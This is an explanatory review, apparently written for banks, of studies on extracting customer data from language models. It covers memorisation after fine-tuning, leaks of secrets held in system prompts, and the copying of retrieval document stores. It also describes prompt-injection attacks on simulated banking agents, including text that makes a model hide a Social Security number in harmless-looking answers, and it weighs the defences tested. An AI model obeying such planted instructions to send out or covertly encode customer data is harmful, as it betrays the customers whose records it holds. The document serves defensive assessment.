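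The hospital counts also need careful interpretation because they include any generated name that appears anywhere in the records, even if the model put it in the wrong place. A model that generates enough common German surnames will match many by chance. When the researchers reworded their prompts to encourage the model to continue the text, it produced 17,282 different matching names before fine-tuning and 17,725 after, so nearly all of the matches after fine-tuning were probably due to chance.

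### Card numbers and the choice of training text

How a developer sets up the training can matter more than which model they use. In *A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova (2025) created up to 1,000 fictional customers and fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to recommend products to them. Each training example paired a prompt containing the customer's name and card number with a reply naming a product. The researchers attacked the model by giving it the start of a customer's prompt and letting it fill in the card number.

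Memorisation appeared suddenly when the researchers updated all the model's weights using data on 100 customers. The model reproduced none of the card numbers in full after 15 passes through the data, but 98 after 16. A widely used method that needs less computation trains only a small set of added weights. With that method and slightly longer prompts, the model reproduced 2 of 100 numbers after 15 passes and 28 after 20.

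By the sixteenth pass, the model's results on new examples were getting worse, a standard sign that training has gone on too long, and a careful developer would have stopped earlier. When the researchers trained on 1,000 customers for only two passes, the model reproduced no card numbers. The 98% figure therefore shows what can happen when training is careless, and it would be misleading to quote it as the normal risk.

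The results also depended heavily on which text the model was trained to predict. By default, the software adjusted the weights to make the whole example more probable, including the card number in the prompt. When the researchers adjusted them to make only the reply more probable, the model was not directly trained to predict the card number. The same attack then recovered none of the 100 numbers, and the model's guesses were typically worse than random digits. A bank could make this change with little downside, since an assistant doesn't need to generate customers' questions. It would not protect personal details in the replies.

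### Whether repetition makes a record easier to extract

Several studies have found that models are more likely to reveal details that are repeated often in their training data. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 0.2% of the Enron email addresses that appeared once in the training data, but 26.9% of those that appeared at least 50 times. The rate barely changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern.

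Far fewer repetitions can be enough in fine-tuning. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, including 2,000 that contained a phone number. They repeated some of these emails up to five times, then gave each model the text before the number and checked whether it produced the exact digits.

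| Model | Seen once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The figures for phone numbers seen once may overstate the risk. They suggest that a third or more could leak after appearing in a single email, but the Enron emails are public, so both models could have seen them before fine-tuning, and many of the numbers are in email signatures that recur across messages. The table does not include results from before fine-tuning, which would have shown how much the models already leaked. The rise in leakage from one appearance to five is more convincing, because both models show it.

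Szep and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that repetition predicts leakage poorly. In their hospital records, how often a name appeared explained only 24% of the variation in how often the model revealed it (R² = 0.237). Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, and the model memorised those only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger than usual.

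These findings are compatible because repetition can greatly raise the average chance of a leak while leaving the outcome for any one person uncertain. An R² of 0.237 still reflects a positive relationship, with a correlation of about 0.49. In the Enron results, addresses that appeared at least 50 times were more than 100 times as likely to leak as those that appeared once, yet nearly three quarters of the frequently repeated addresses did not leak in any of the 63 runs.

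The experiments also differed in what they repeated. Al Sahili and colleagues duplicated whole emails, so each phone number always followed the same words, which the test prompt reused. A doctor's or patient's name can recur in many different sentences, and then no single sentence gets much reinforcement. The hospital task also did little to make the model learn names, because the researchers had masked them in the text it was trained to produce. The hospital counts also included lucky guesses, which would weaken any link with repetition.

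Removing duplicate documents before training is worthwhile for a bank, but it will not make the remaining records safe. A duplicated letter that always puts an account number after the same words is probably a greater risk than a name that appears in fifty different complaints. Extra training passes over the same data have a similar effect to duplicates.

### Checking whether an extracted detail is real

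An attacker who obtains a phone number from a model may not know whether it is genuine. Membership inference could in principle help the attacker choose the best of several candidate answers, or decide whether to trust the answer they have.

Al Sahili and colleagues found that elaborate methods of choosing between a model's outputs barely improved the extraction of training data. They gave GPT-Neo-1.3B the first halves of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 possible second halves for each passage, and compared methods of choosing between them. Picking the one to which the model assigned the highest probability gave the correct text 50.8% of the time. The best of ten more elaborate methods did so 51.0% of the time.

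Membership inference was more useful for the second task. About half of the chosen passages were wrong, so an attacker would benefit from filtering them. With a filter that wrongly accepted 5% of the incorrect passages, the model's own probabilities identified 37% of the correct ones, and the best method identified 41%. On the phone numbers from the fine-tuned models, the simple method ranked a correct number above an incorrect one about 91% of the time, and the elaborate methods gave no consistent improvement. An attacker would need the model's token probabilities for any of this, and a bank has no reason to show them in a chat window.

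The card-number experiment gives an example of what such probabilities could reveal. Vavekanand and colleagues went back to a model whose training had counted only the replies. They tried 100 possible card numbers in a customer's prompt and measured how well the model then predicted the known reply. The true number came in the top two about 25% of the time, when chance would give 2%. Suppose an attacker has a stolen list of 100 card numbers and wants to know which one belongs to a particular customer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a number in the top two is the right one is

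0.25 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 12.5%,

up from 1% before the test. If the attacker has no list and must guess all 16 digits, the same calculation gives about one chance in 800 trillion. The model leaks a little information either way, but only someone who already holds stolen data could use it.

### How far the results carry to a bank

It is unclear which financial firms fine-tune language models on customer records. These experiments have little relevance to firms that only put records in the context of an outside company's model. For firms that do fine-tune, the risk depends on what users can see. If a bank trained a document-sorting model like Szep and colleagues' and its software returned only the document type, an outsider could not read the model's continuations. An assistant that writes free text would give outsiders many more opportunities to extract training data.

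In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker also already knew a lot. Szep and colleagues supplied the exact words that came before each detail. Vavekanand and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the customer except the card number, and could remove the formatting that chat software normally adds around a user's message. Du and colleagues note that other studies of extraction from fine-tuned models often assume public access to the weights, which a bank would normally keep private. An employee, a former spouse or a criminal with records from an earlier breach might have the customer's details, but few of them would have such close access to the model.

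An attacker who knows only the subject of the fine-tuning data and sees only the model's answers can still recover some of that data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) did this with models of 8 and 14 billion weights. After three passes of fine-tuning, they recovered about 2% of the training questions almost word for word. When the attacker had also contributed a small number of malicious examples to the training data, the rate rose three- to fourfold, and filters missed most of those examples. The data were maths and coding questions, which are easier to ask for by topic than a particular customer's complaint. But a bank that fine-tunes on its customer chats lets members of the public write part of its training data, so an attacker could add malicious examples through those chats.

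Model size is another difficulty in applying these results, since the fine-tuning experiments mostly used models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Among models tested on their pre-training data, larger ones consistently leaked more. Al Sahili and colleagues extracted 19.8% of their test passages from a model with 125 million weights and 70.6% from one with six billion. The effect of size was less consistent in fine-tuning experiments. On the hospital records, Szep and colleagues found that larger models revealed more names before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not reliably increase the number for models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

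Large hosted models also have alignment, filters and usage limits that small open models lack. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that these protections make extraction harder without removing what the model has memorised. Their most effective attack required permission to fine-tune the model, which a bank's customers would not have but some of its staff or suppliers might. A bank that fine-tunes a hosted model could measure its exposure by planting fictitious customer records in the training data and trying to extract them, both through the customer app and with its developers' wider access.

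## Experiments on extracting data from the context

The simplest test for context leakage is to give a model a secret and ask for it. Recent commercial models usually refuse, so researchers have turned to less direct methods. One group looked for traces of a secret in harmless answers, and several others tried to copy the document store behind a retrieval system.

### Traces of a secret number

Fairoze and colleagues put a random number in the system prompts of eight commercial models and instructed the models to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then sent unrelated requests, many of them for lists of random numbers, and trained a small language model to guess the secret number from the answers.

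| Length of secret | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 100% on six models, 99% on Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% on GPT-5.4 nano | 10% |
| Two digits | 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| Four digits | 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| Eight digits | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of individual digits |

The eight-digit figure is the average accuracy for single digits, and the chance of getting the whole number right is much smaller. If errors on different digits are independent, that chance is at most

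0.41⁸ ≈ 0.0008,

or about one in 1,250. This is far better than a random guess, but almost every attempt on an eight-digit account number would still fail. The first digit leaked most, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the attack always recovered it.

These results are all best cases, because the researchers chose the request and guessing method that worked best for each model and length. The 82% result for Claude Opus 4.6 came from a method that adapted each request to the digits already guessed. With fixed requests, the result was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive method did worse than fixed requests, at 23% compared with 44%.

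Requests for lists or grids of numbers produced most of the leakage, while open-ended writing tasks leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. A banking assistant that answers only banking questions would give an attacker fewer chances to make the most revealing requests.

Ordinary conversation still leaked some information. In a separate test, the researchers used 178 real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and a one-digit secret. After removing every digit from the answers, they could still guess the secret from the remaining wording 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6. On GPT-5.4, they could guess it 41% of the time from measurements of the answer's length alone. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the same methods did no better than that when the researchers shuffled the secrets during training.

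Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were much more resistant. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither leaked more than expected by chance when secrets had four or more digits. This cannot be true of every digit, because they also report that the attack found the first digit of eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time on seven of the eight models, and those seven must include Grok 4.1 Fast.

The researchers also suggest that more capable models leak more, but their evidence is thin. Of the eight models, those with higher scores in a public ranking produced less varied numbers, which is only an indirect sign of leakage. Leaving out either of two models makes the relationship statistically insignificant.

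### Inferring facts from routine messages

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could infer facts about a person, such as a health condition or a financial event. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine tasks, such as writing an email, with random selections of facts about one user in its context. The selections came from 15 facts in the user's profile, of the kind that assistants store between conversations. A second model, trained for this, read the results and guessed which facts the context had contained.

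The attack correctly flagged 63.8% of the facts that were present and wrongly flagged 31.9% of those that were absent, an advantage of 0.319. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions had an advantage of 0.058. In one example, the email never mentioned that the user had read two books about adoption, but the attack worked out that the context said so.

The attack raises so many false alarms that it would be a poor way to pick out individual customers. Suppose one customer in ten has missed a loan payment, and the attack works as well on that fact as it did overall. Among 1,000 customers, it would flag about 64 of the 100 who missed a payment and 287 of the 900 who did not, so fewer than one in five of those flagged would have missed a payment. When the researchers set the attack to match the other model's false-positive rate of 2.4%, it found only 14% of the facts that were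 present. They report one result for all 15 facts, so it is unclear how well the attack works on financial ones.

The same email, addressed to a performance review committee, also openly mentioned an inheritance dispute and gave a court case number. Its readers would have learned about the dispute without any attack.

### A Social Security number in an assistant's memory

Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to try to extract a nine-digit Social Security number, which American banks commonly hold. They built a personal assistant with a random number in its memory file, surrounded by up to 256,000 tokens of other material. Asking directly for the number never worked. They then used text that made the model encode the leading digit, and later the other eight, in a harmless-looking feature of its answer.

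| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 of 70 trials (97%) | 62 of 70 (89%) |
| Other eight recovered, where the first attempt worked | 52 of 68 (76%) | 29 of 62 (47%) |
| **All nine recovered** | **52 of 70 (74%)** | **29 of 70 (41%)** |
| Number also written out in plain text | 69 of 70 (99%) | 0 of 70 |

The percentages in the second row cover only the trials in which the attack had already found the first digit, so on their own they overstate the attack's success. Multiplying them by the percentages in the first row gives the overall rates, 74% and 41%.

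Claude Opus 4.6 almost always wrote the number out in full while working out how to encode it. An attacker who could see that text could read the number without decoding it. A filter for nine-digit numbers could also catch it there, but would have found nothing in Gemini's answers.

This experiment shows that an attacker can hide stolen data in an answer that looks harmless, but it provides little evidence about accidental leakage, because the attacker's instructions created the hidden signal. The evidence that ordinary answers leak comes from the tests with random numbers and user profiles.

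### Why protecting a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the instruction to keep a number private helps to cause the leak. A model with this instruction tends to leave the number out of its answers, even where it would normally appear by chance. In a long list of random two-digit numbers, each one should make up about 1% of the list, so a number that never appears stands out. The researchers call this suppression and measure it as

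suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model outputs the protected number ÷ rate expected by chance).

A score of 1 means that the number never appears, and 0 means that it appears as often as chance would predict.

The best evidence that the model was not simply leaking whatever was in its context comes from contexts that contained several numbers of the same length, only one of them protected. The attack recovered the protected two-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro 54% to 62% of the time, but the other numbers less than 1% of the time.

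Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leaked heavily and those that barely leaked. It does not explain the differences among the leaky models, since Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed the secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

Surprisingly, the attack on Claude Opus 4.6 guessed 64% of digits correctly when the system prompt contained a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% when it contained a one-line instruction. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily regardless of the instruction's wording. The test closest to a bank's data used a memory file that listed an account PIN, with a general note to keep everything confidential. The attack guessed 66% of the PIN's digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro but did worse than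 chance on the other five models in this test.

Those low scores do not prove that a short instruction is safe. The researchers trained their guessing model on one wording and reused it for the others, so it may have missed traces left by the others. An attacker who trained on the short wording might do better. The test also used only ten secrets for scoring.

Suppression may not fully explain the leakage either. It is less obvious why avoiding a number would leave traces in an answer's length or in text with every digit removed, although a model avoiding the number seven might, for example, give six suggestions instead. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, also leaked heavily before its developers trained it to follow instructions, and further training increased the leakage.

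### What the attacker needs

To guess a number this way, an attacker must know its length, and the firm's instructions must tell the model to protect that number specifically. A general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The attacker does not need the exact system prompt. An attacker who does not know which model the firm uses can try a method trained on another model, which sometimes works.

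At August 2026 prices, collecting enough answers to attack two-digit secrets cost about $54 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the adaptive four-digit attack cost about $5,000. An eight-digit attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $33,000. But an attacker would pay this preparation cost only once and could then use the trained guesser against any firm that uses the same model and has a suitable secret.

Other numbers in the context can make the attack much harder. In the tests with several four-digit numbers, the attack recovered the protected one only 0.3% to 2.3% of the time. That is at least 30 times the rate expected by chance, but far below the headline figure of 82%. These tests did not use the adaptive method, so the extra numbers may account for only part of the difference. Real secrets also differ from random ones. Many people base a PIN on a date, which could help or hinder the attack.

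### Copying a document store

To copy a retrieval system's document store, an attacker must get the search to fetch documents they have not yet seen, and then get the model to repeat them.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two steps separately. They ran six published attack methods against several models and four document collections, with 200 queries per attack. Overall leakage was close to

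share of documents fetched × share of queries that made the model repeat them.

One collection, FiQA, contains public questions and answers about finance, not customer records. The first three columns of figures below show how one attack method performed on FiQA, and the last shows the highest leakage from any of the six methods.

| Model | New documents fetched | Queries that led to repetition | Documents leaked | Leaked by the best method |
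|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.7% | 98.5% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.1% | 99.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| o4-mini | 68.4% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 72.0% | 45.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.6% | 26.5% | 13.6% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 57.5% |

The search retrieved about the same share of documents with every model, so nearly all of the difference in this attack came from whether the model repeated them. DeepSeek-V3 looks almost eight times safer than Gemini 3 Flash in this attack, but with the best method for each model, the extraction rates are 57.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 66.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A bank that tested only one attack could easily choose a model for a safety advantage that another attack would mostly remove.

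The percentages for documents are shares of the maximum number of passages that 200 queries could have retrieved, not of the whole store. If each search returns five passages, for example, 200 queries can retrieve at most 1,000. Leaking 66% of those would reveal 660 passages, less than 1% of a store of 100,000, but that could still expose hundreds of customers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models that followed instructions better tended to leak more. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.58) and would account for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. A model that reliably does what users ask is useful to a bank's customers, but it may also be more likely to follow a request to repeat the documents in its context.

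### Leakage rates in smaller stores and financial documents

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how much of a document store an ordinary user could copy. They built stores of 1,000 medical conversations or company emails. Each query returned ten documents, so copying a whole store would take at least 100 queries, even if no document came up twice.

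On the medical store, the attack extracted between 25.5% and 30.4% of the documents in 100 queries, depending on the model. After 300 queries, it had extracted 36.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48% to 49% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. It extracted nothing from the models without the store, so the documents must have come from the context, not the models' weights.

An instruction in the system prompt not to disclose the documents stopped most older attacks on the commercial models. It made little difference to the new attack, which still extracted 34% of the document store from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 46% to 49% from the other models. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones, but the comparison shows why an instruction should not be tested only with old attacks.

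The evidence most directly relevant to finance comes from synthetic documents containing labelled personal details. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, sent 250 queries to a store of these documents, and each search returned three passages. They extracted 593 different passages with Llama 2 7B, 662 with Qwen2 72B and 702 with ChatGPT-4, which is between 79% and 94% of the maximum possible 750.

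More than 99% of the new method's queries revealed at least one personal detail, compared with 10% to 38% for five earlier methods on the same documents, so the attacker's skill made a large difference. The models were older and had no extra defences, so the results are better evidence of what an unprotected system can leak than of what a bank's system would leak today.

Lyu and colleagues also report total counts that include duplicates, and some of these totals are well over 1,000. The searches could not have returned that many passages, so the totals presumably count some passages more than once. The counts of different passages are more reliable.

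### Stricter search thresholds

A search normally returns the few passages closest to the question, even if none of them is very close. A bank can instead set a minimum similarity score and return only passages that meet it. This should block strange queries an attacker designs to reach unexplored parts of the store, while letting genuine questions through.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested data extraction on medical conversations, company emails and two sets of text about fictional characters. They measured new documents as a share of all the documents fetched. A threshold cut this share from 60.9% to 24.0% for a method that uses unnatural strings of words to reach new documents, but the share rose from 24.5% to 31.3% for a method that asks natural-sounding questions.

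That rise could come from the threshold mostly removing repeats, rather than from the attacker obtaining more documents. The result still shows that a threshold offers little protection against someone who asks plausible questions. The model usually paraphrased the documents in reply to such questions, so the attacker obtained less exact text, but a stranger could still learn from a paraphrase that a named customer is behind on their mortgage.

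A minimum score of 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, stopped nearly every attack, bringing the share of new documents close to zero for almost all methods. But as Qi and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.3 to 0.7, the search also missed many more of the documents that genuine users needed.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Even when a threshold removed about half of the relevant documents, the extraction rate was 24.6% after the minimum number of queries. A bank that used this threshold would make its assistant much less useful and still let an attacker copy almost a quarter of the document store.

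Returning fewer documents per search did not prevent extraction either. When He and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 20, they could still extract about 30% of the store in the minimum number of queries. That minimum is higher when each search returns fewer documents, so the change mainly slows an attacker down. It would be more useful combined with a limit on queries per user.

### Adding public documents and rewriting private ones

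Another defense is to mix public documents into the store, so that an attacker's searches return harmless text more often. He and colleagues tested this by adding Wikipedia text to their medical store. The attack eventually extracted 44.2% of the medical documents when the store held one Wikipedia document for every five medical ones, and 33.5% when it held equal numbers of each.

The public documents had almost no effect on the early part of the attack. After the minimum number of queries, the extraction rate was between 21.3% and 23.6% whatever the mixture. Once an attacker has found one private record, they can ask about similar ones, and public articles on other subjects do not interfere. A bank's document store may already contain many public product terms, but this result gives little reason to think they protect the customer letters stored with them.

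A bank could also have another model rewrite the documents before they reach the assistant. In tests by He and colleagues, rephrasing reduced the eventual extraction rate from 45.5% to 36.7%. Summarising reduced it to zero because the test counted only near-exact copies, but the extracted summaries were still very close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.911 out of 1. Summarising also made normal answers worse, and an AI judge preferred them to the unprotected system's answers only 19.6% of the time.

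Some features that improve search can also help attackers. Many systems turn one question into several differently worded searches to find more relevant material. Zhang and colleagues found that this allowed even badly designed attacks to reach more of the stored data. Re-sorting the results by relevance made almost no difference to leakage.

### Shared stores and single-customer assistants

The document-store experiments apply most directly to a bank that keeps many customers' records in one store and lets any user's question search all of it. The attacker in these studies is an ordinary user who can only type questions and read answers. At such a bank, any customer with a login could attempt the same attack, and the documents at risk would be other customers' letters, complaints or case notes.

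The results would be very different if the bank's software restricted each search to the records of the customer who had logged in, because other customers' documents would never enter the context. None of these studies tested a single-customer store, but this follows from how a model produces its answers. The software has to apply the restriction before the search and, as with the transaction tool described earlier, take the customer number from the login session. The records also need the right labels, because if staff file a letter under the wrong customer, the search will treat it as that customer's own.

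Even with this restriction, a customer could use the extraction methods to get internal notes or other people's details from their own file, but the harm would be limited to that file's contents.

Staff assistants have wider access to records, so they more closely resemble the shared stores in the experiments, and a dishonest employee could use the same methods to copy records in bulk. He and colleagues used 300 queries, which might look suspicious from a retail customer but could be normal for a call centre worker. Restricting each search to the customer whose case is open would reduce the number of records the assistant could retrieve.

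The secret-number experiments can apply even when the context contains only one customer's data. The attacker needs to read answers from an assistant whose context contains someone else's secret. Customers chatting with their own bank would normally see only their own data, so they would gain nothing from this attack. The risk is greater if an assistant writes to outsiders on a customer's behalf, as some agents do. Agents with tools can also leak data in more direct ways.

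An automated identity check could give an attacker almost everything the number-guessing attack needs. Suppose a bank puts a customer's four-digit passcode in the context, with instructions never to reveal it and to check whether the person in the chat knows it. An impostor would then be talking to a model whose context contains a secret of known length and an instruction that names it. The bank can avoid this risk by keeping the passcode out of the context and using ordinary software to compare it with what the person enters.

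## Tests on simulated banking agents

To test whether banking agents would leak customer data, researchers mostly attack them in simulated banks, where a successful attack harms nobody. The next section covers a 2026 test of a real bank's assistant. Attack success rates in the simulations range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than between the agents.

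### How a simulated bank works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated online bank that several later studies have reused. It holds the account of one fictional customer, whose balance, payments and files are data in an ordinary program. The agent has 11 tools for reading or changing these data, for example by listing recent payments or sending money. The researchers wrote 16 tasks for the customer to request, such as paying a bill, and nine goals for an attacker, such as getting the agent to send them as much money as possible.

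Each test combines one task with one goal, so there are 16 × 9 = 144 possible tests. The software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as in the bill, then gives the agent the customer's request. When the agent finishes, a short program compares the bank's records before and after. If the bill was for 98.70, for example, the program looks for a payment of that amount to the right account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

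In addition to the attack success rate, AgentDojo measures how many of the customer's tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. A low attack success rate means little if the agent can't do its job, since an agent that does nothing would also leak no data.

Other simulated banks test the agent with a dishonest caller instead of planted text. A second language model plays the caller, following a script that gives the caller's identity, knowledge, goals and pressure tactics. The bank may also have written policies that the agent must look up and apply. *FinVault* (2026) takes 31 financial scenarios from regulatory cases and runs them with databases that the agent can change, so testers can check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

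### Planted text that asks for customer data

Data theft attacks in AgentDojo target only data in the material the attacker controls. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) extended AgentDojo's simulated bank to cover attacks on any personal data the agent reads while working on a task. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are a baseline rather than a guide to current agents.

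The attack was an indirect prompt injection that told the agent to email some of the customer's details to the attacker. The researchers tested each of the 16 tasks with four versions of it, for 64 tests per model. Most models leaked something in about 20% of tests, and Llama 4 in 40%. The results depended heavily on which details the attacker asked for.

| Details requested | Result |
|---|---|
| Balance and address | The attack succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4 |
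| Password and one other detail | Only GPT-3.5 Turbo (19%) and Llama 4 (13%) revealed the password |
| Password and two other details | Most models revealed the password at least once |
| Password alone | The attack never succeeded, except on Llama 4 |

The average of 20% does not show this contrast. The request for a balance and address made up a quarter of the tests, so its 93% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would produce an average of 23% even if every other request failed. Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training probably made the models cautious about passwords. That caution did not extend to other personal data, and a bank has little reason to let an agent read passwords.

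Some of these successful attacks may not have given the attacker anything. In code the researchers published for a wider set of requests, a detail counts as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or in the record of its tool calls. The output normally goes to the customer, who is entitled to see their own balance. Several sample responses in the paper simply state the customer's balance and city. These responses show that the agent followed the planted text, but the attacker would learn the balance only if the agent also sent it to them.

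### A wider range of banking tasks

Alizadeh and colleagues then used language models to help create 32 more tasks, such as checking a credit score or reporting a stolen card, and tested GPT-4o on all 48. They report an average success rate of about 15%, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 20% because that figure covered six models. For GPT-4o alone, the rate rose from 7.8% on the original 16 tasks to 11.4% on all 48. The paper does not explain why its detailed results give 11.4% when its text gives 15%.

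The attack worked best when the customer's own request involved account information, login details or security settings, and less well when it involved payments. An instruction to send out account details may stand out less when the agent is already looking them up. If this pattern holds for newer models, an assistant that only answers questions about accounts could be more prone to leaks than one that mainly makes payments, as long as it can send data out.

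In a separate test, addressing the model and the customer by name also raised the attacker's success rate, from 12.7% to 16.8%. Someone who sends a customer money will often know the customer's name, and could guess which model the bank uses.

### What the defences cost

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four defences on GPT-4o. The first puts delimiters around each tool result and uses the system prompt to tell the model to ignore instructions between them. The second repeats the customer's request after every tool call. The third is a detector that scans tool results and stops the agent if it finds an apparent attack. The fourth is a tool filter: the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and cannot use the others.

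| Defence | Tasks completed (of 16) | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed (of 48) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeated request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

The columns for completed tasks show how the agent performed when nobody was attacking it. With the detector, it failed more than half of ordinary requests, which would make it nearly useless to a bank's customers. With delimiters, it failed fewer of these requests, but attacks succeeded almost as often as with no defense.

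A bank could reach opposite conclusions about either of the other two defences depending on which set of tasks it tested. Repeating the request stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but the agent could complete only a quarter of those tasks. On the 48 tasks, it barely reduced task completion but stopped only about a third of the attacks. The tool filter was clearly the best defence on the 48 tasks, but it cut the share of tasks completed on the original 16 from 87.5% to 50%.

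The results on the 16 tasks are also based on very few successful attacks. With 64 tests, 7.8% is five successes and 3.1% is two. Even zero successes in 64 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

A tool filter cannot help when the customer's task needs the same tools as the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found was the case in 17% of AgentDojo's tests. For example, an agent asked to email a statement to a customer's accountant needs both the account lookup and the email tool, and an attacker may need only those two tools.

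### The same text in a different place

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models, some of them much newer. They put exactly the same text either in a tool's results or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. These are some of the attack success rates in the simulated bank:

| Model | Text in the tool's results | Text in the tool's description |
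|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.8% | 8.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash appears about ten times safer than GPT-4.1 in one column and almost nine times more vulnerable in the other. Moving the text reversed the order of 43 of the 78 pairs of models (55%). The results don't measure leakage alone, because the attacker's goals included payments, but the text's position would also affect any ranking of models by how well they protect data.

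A stranger can put text into a tool's results by writing a payment reference, but only the tool's supplier, or someone who has tampered with the tool, can change its description. GPT-5.4's score of zero in 144 tests is therefore encouraging evidence about attacks through payment references. However, the true rate could still be about 2%, and the result applies only to the kind of wording the researchers tried.

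Sakib and colleagues also tested defences in the simulated bank, using three of the models. The tool filter stopped every attack in both positions, but the share of tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. Repeating the request reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate through descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%.

### Dishonest callers

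*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests an agent against an attacker who talks to it directly, unlike AgentDojo's bank, where the customer is honest and the attacker never speaks to the agent. The simulated bank in *FraudBench* has 125 fictional customers, 126 accounts and 698 internal policy documents. The agent has 17 tools for checking identities, changing contact details, resetting PINs, moving money or passing the caller to a human.

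The test consists of 107 hand-written scenarios. Ninety cover ten kinds of fraud, with nine scenarios each, and the other 17 are longer attacks with several steps. GPT-5.4 Nano plays the caller and cannot search the bank's database, so it can obtain a protected detail only if the agent reveals it. Nine scenarios test data exfiltration, which means getting data to someone who should not have it.

| Model | All scenarios defended | Data exfiltration defended | 95% interval for data exfiltration |
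|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 8 of 9 | 57% to 98% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 57.9% | 8 of 9 | 57% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 7 of 9 | 45% to 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 5 of 9 | 27% to 81% |

The models resisted data exfiltration better than fraud in general. Together they defended against 28 of 36 exfiltration attempts, or 78%, compared with 56% across all scenarios. They did worst on scenarios involving money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. No model defended against more than two of those nine scenarios.

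Nine scenarios are too few to give a reliable rate. The 95% intervals in the table show the range of true rates that would be reasonably compatible with each result. A model that could defend only 60% of such attacks in the long run would still defend at least eight out of nine about 7% of the time:

9 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4 + 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.07.

Even the gap between the best and worst models could easily be due to chance. If two equally good models together defended against 13 of 18 attempts, their successes would be split 8 to 5, or more unevenly, about 29% of the time. The results therefore do not show that gpt-oss-120b protects customer data worse than the others.

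### What a failure means in FraudBench

Each model attempted each scenario only once, so a model that passed a scenario might fail it on the next attempt. Pai and Xian describe the current results as preliminary and plan four attempts per scenario in a later version.

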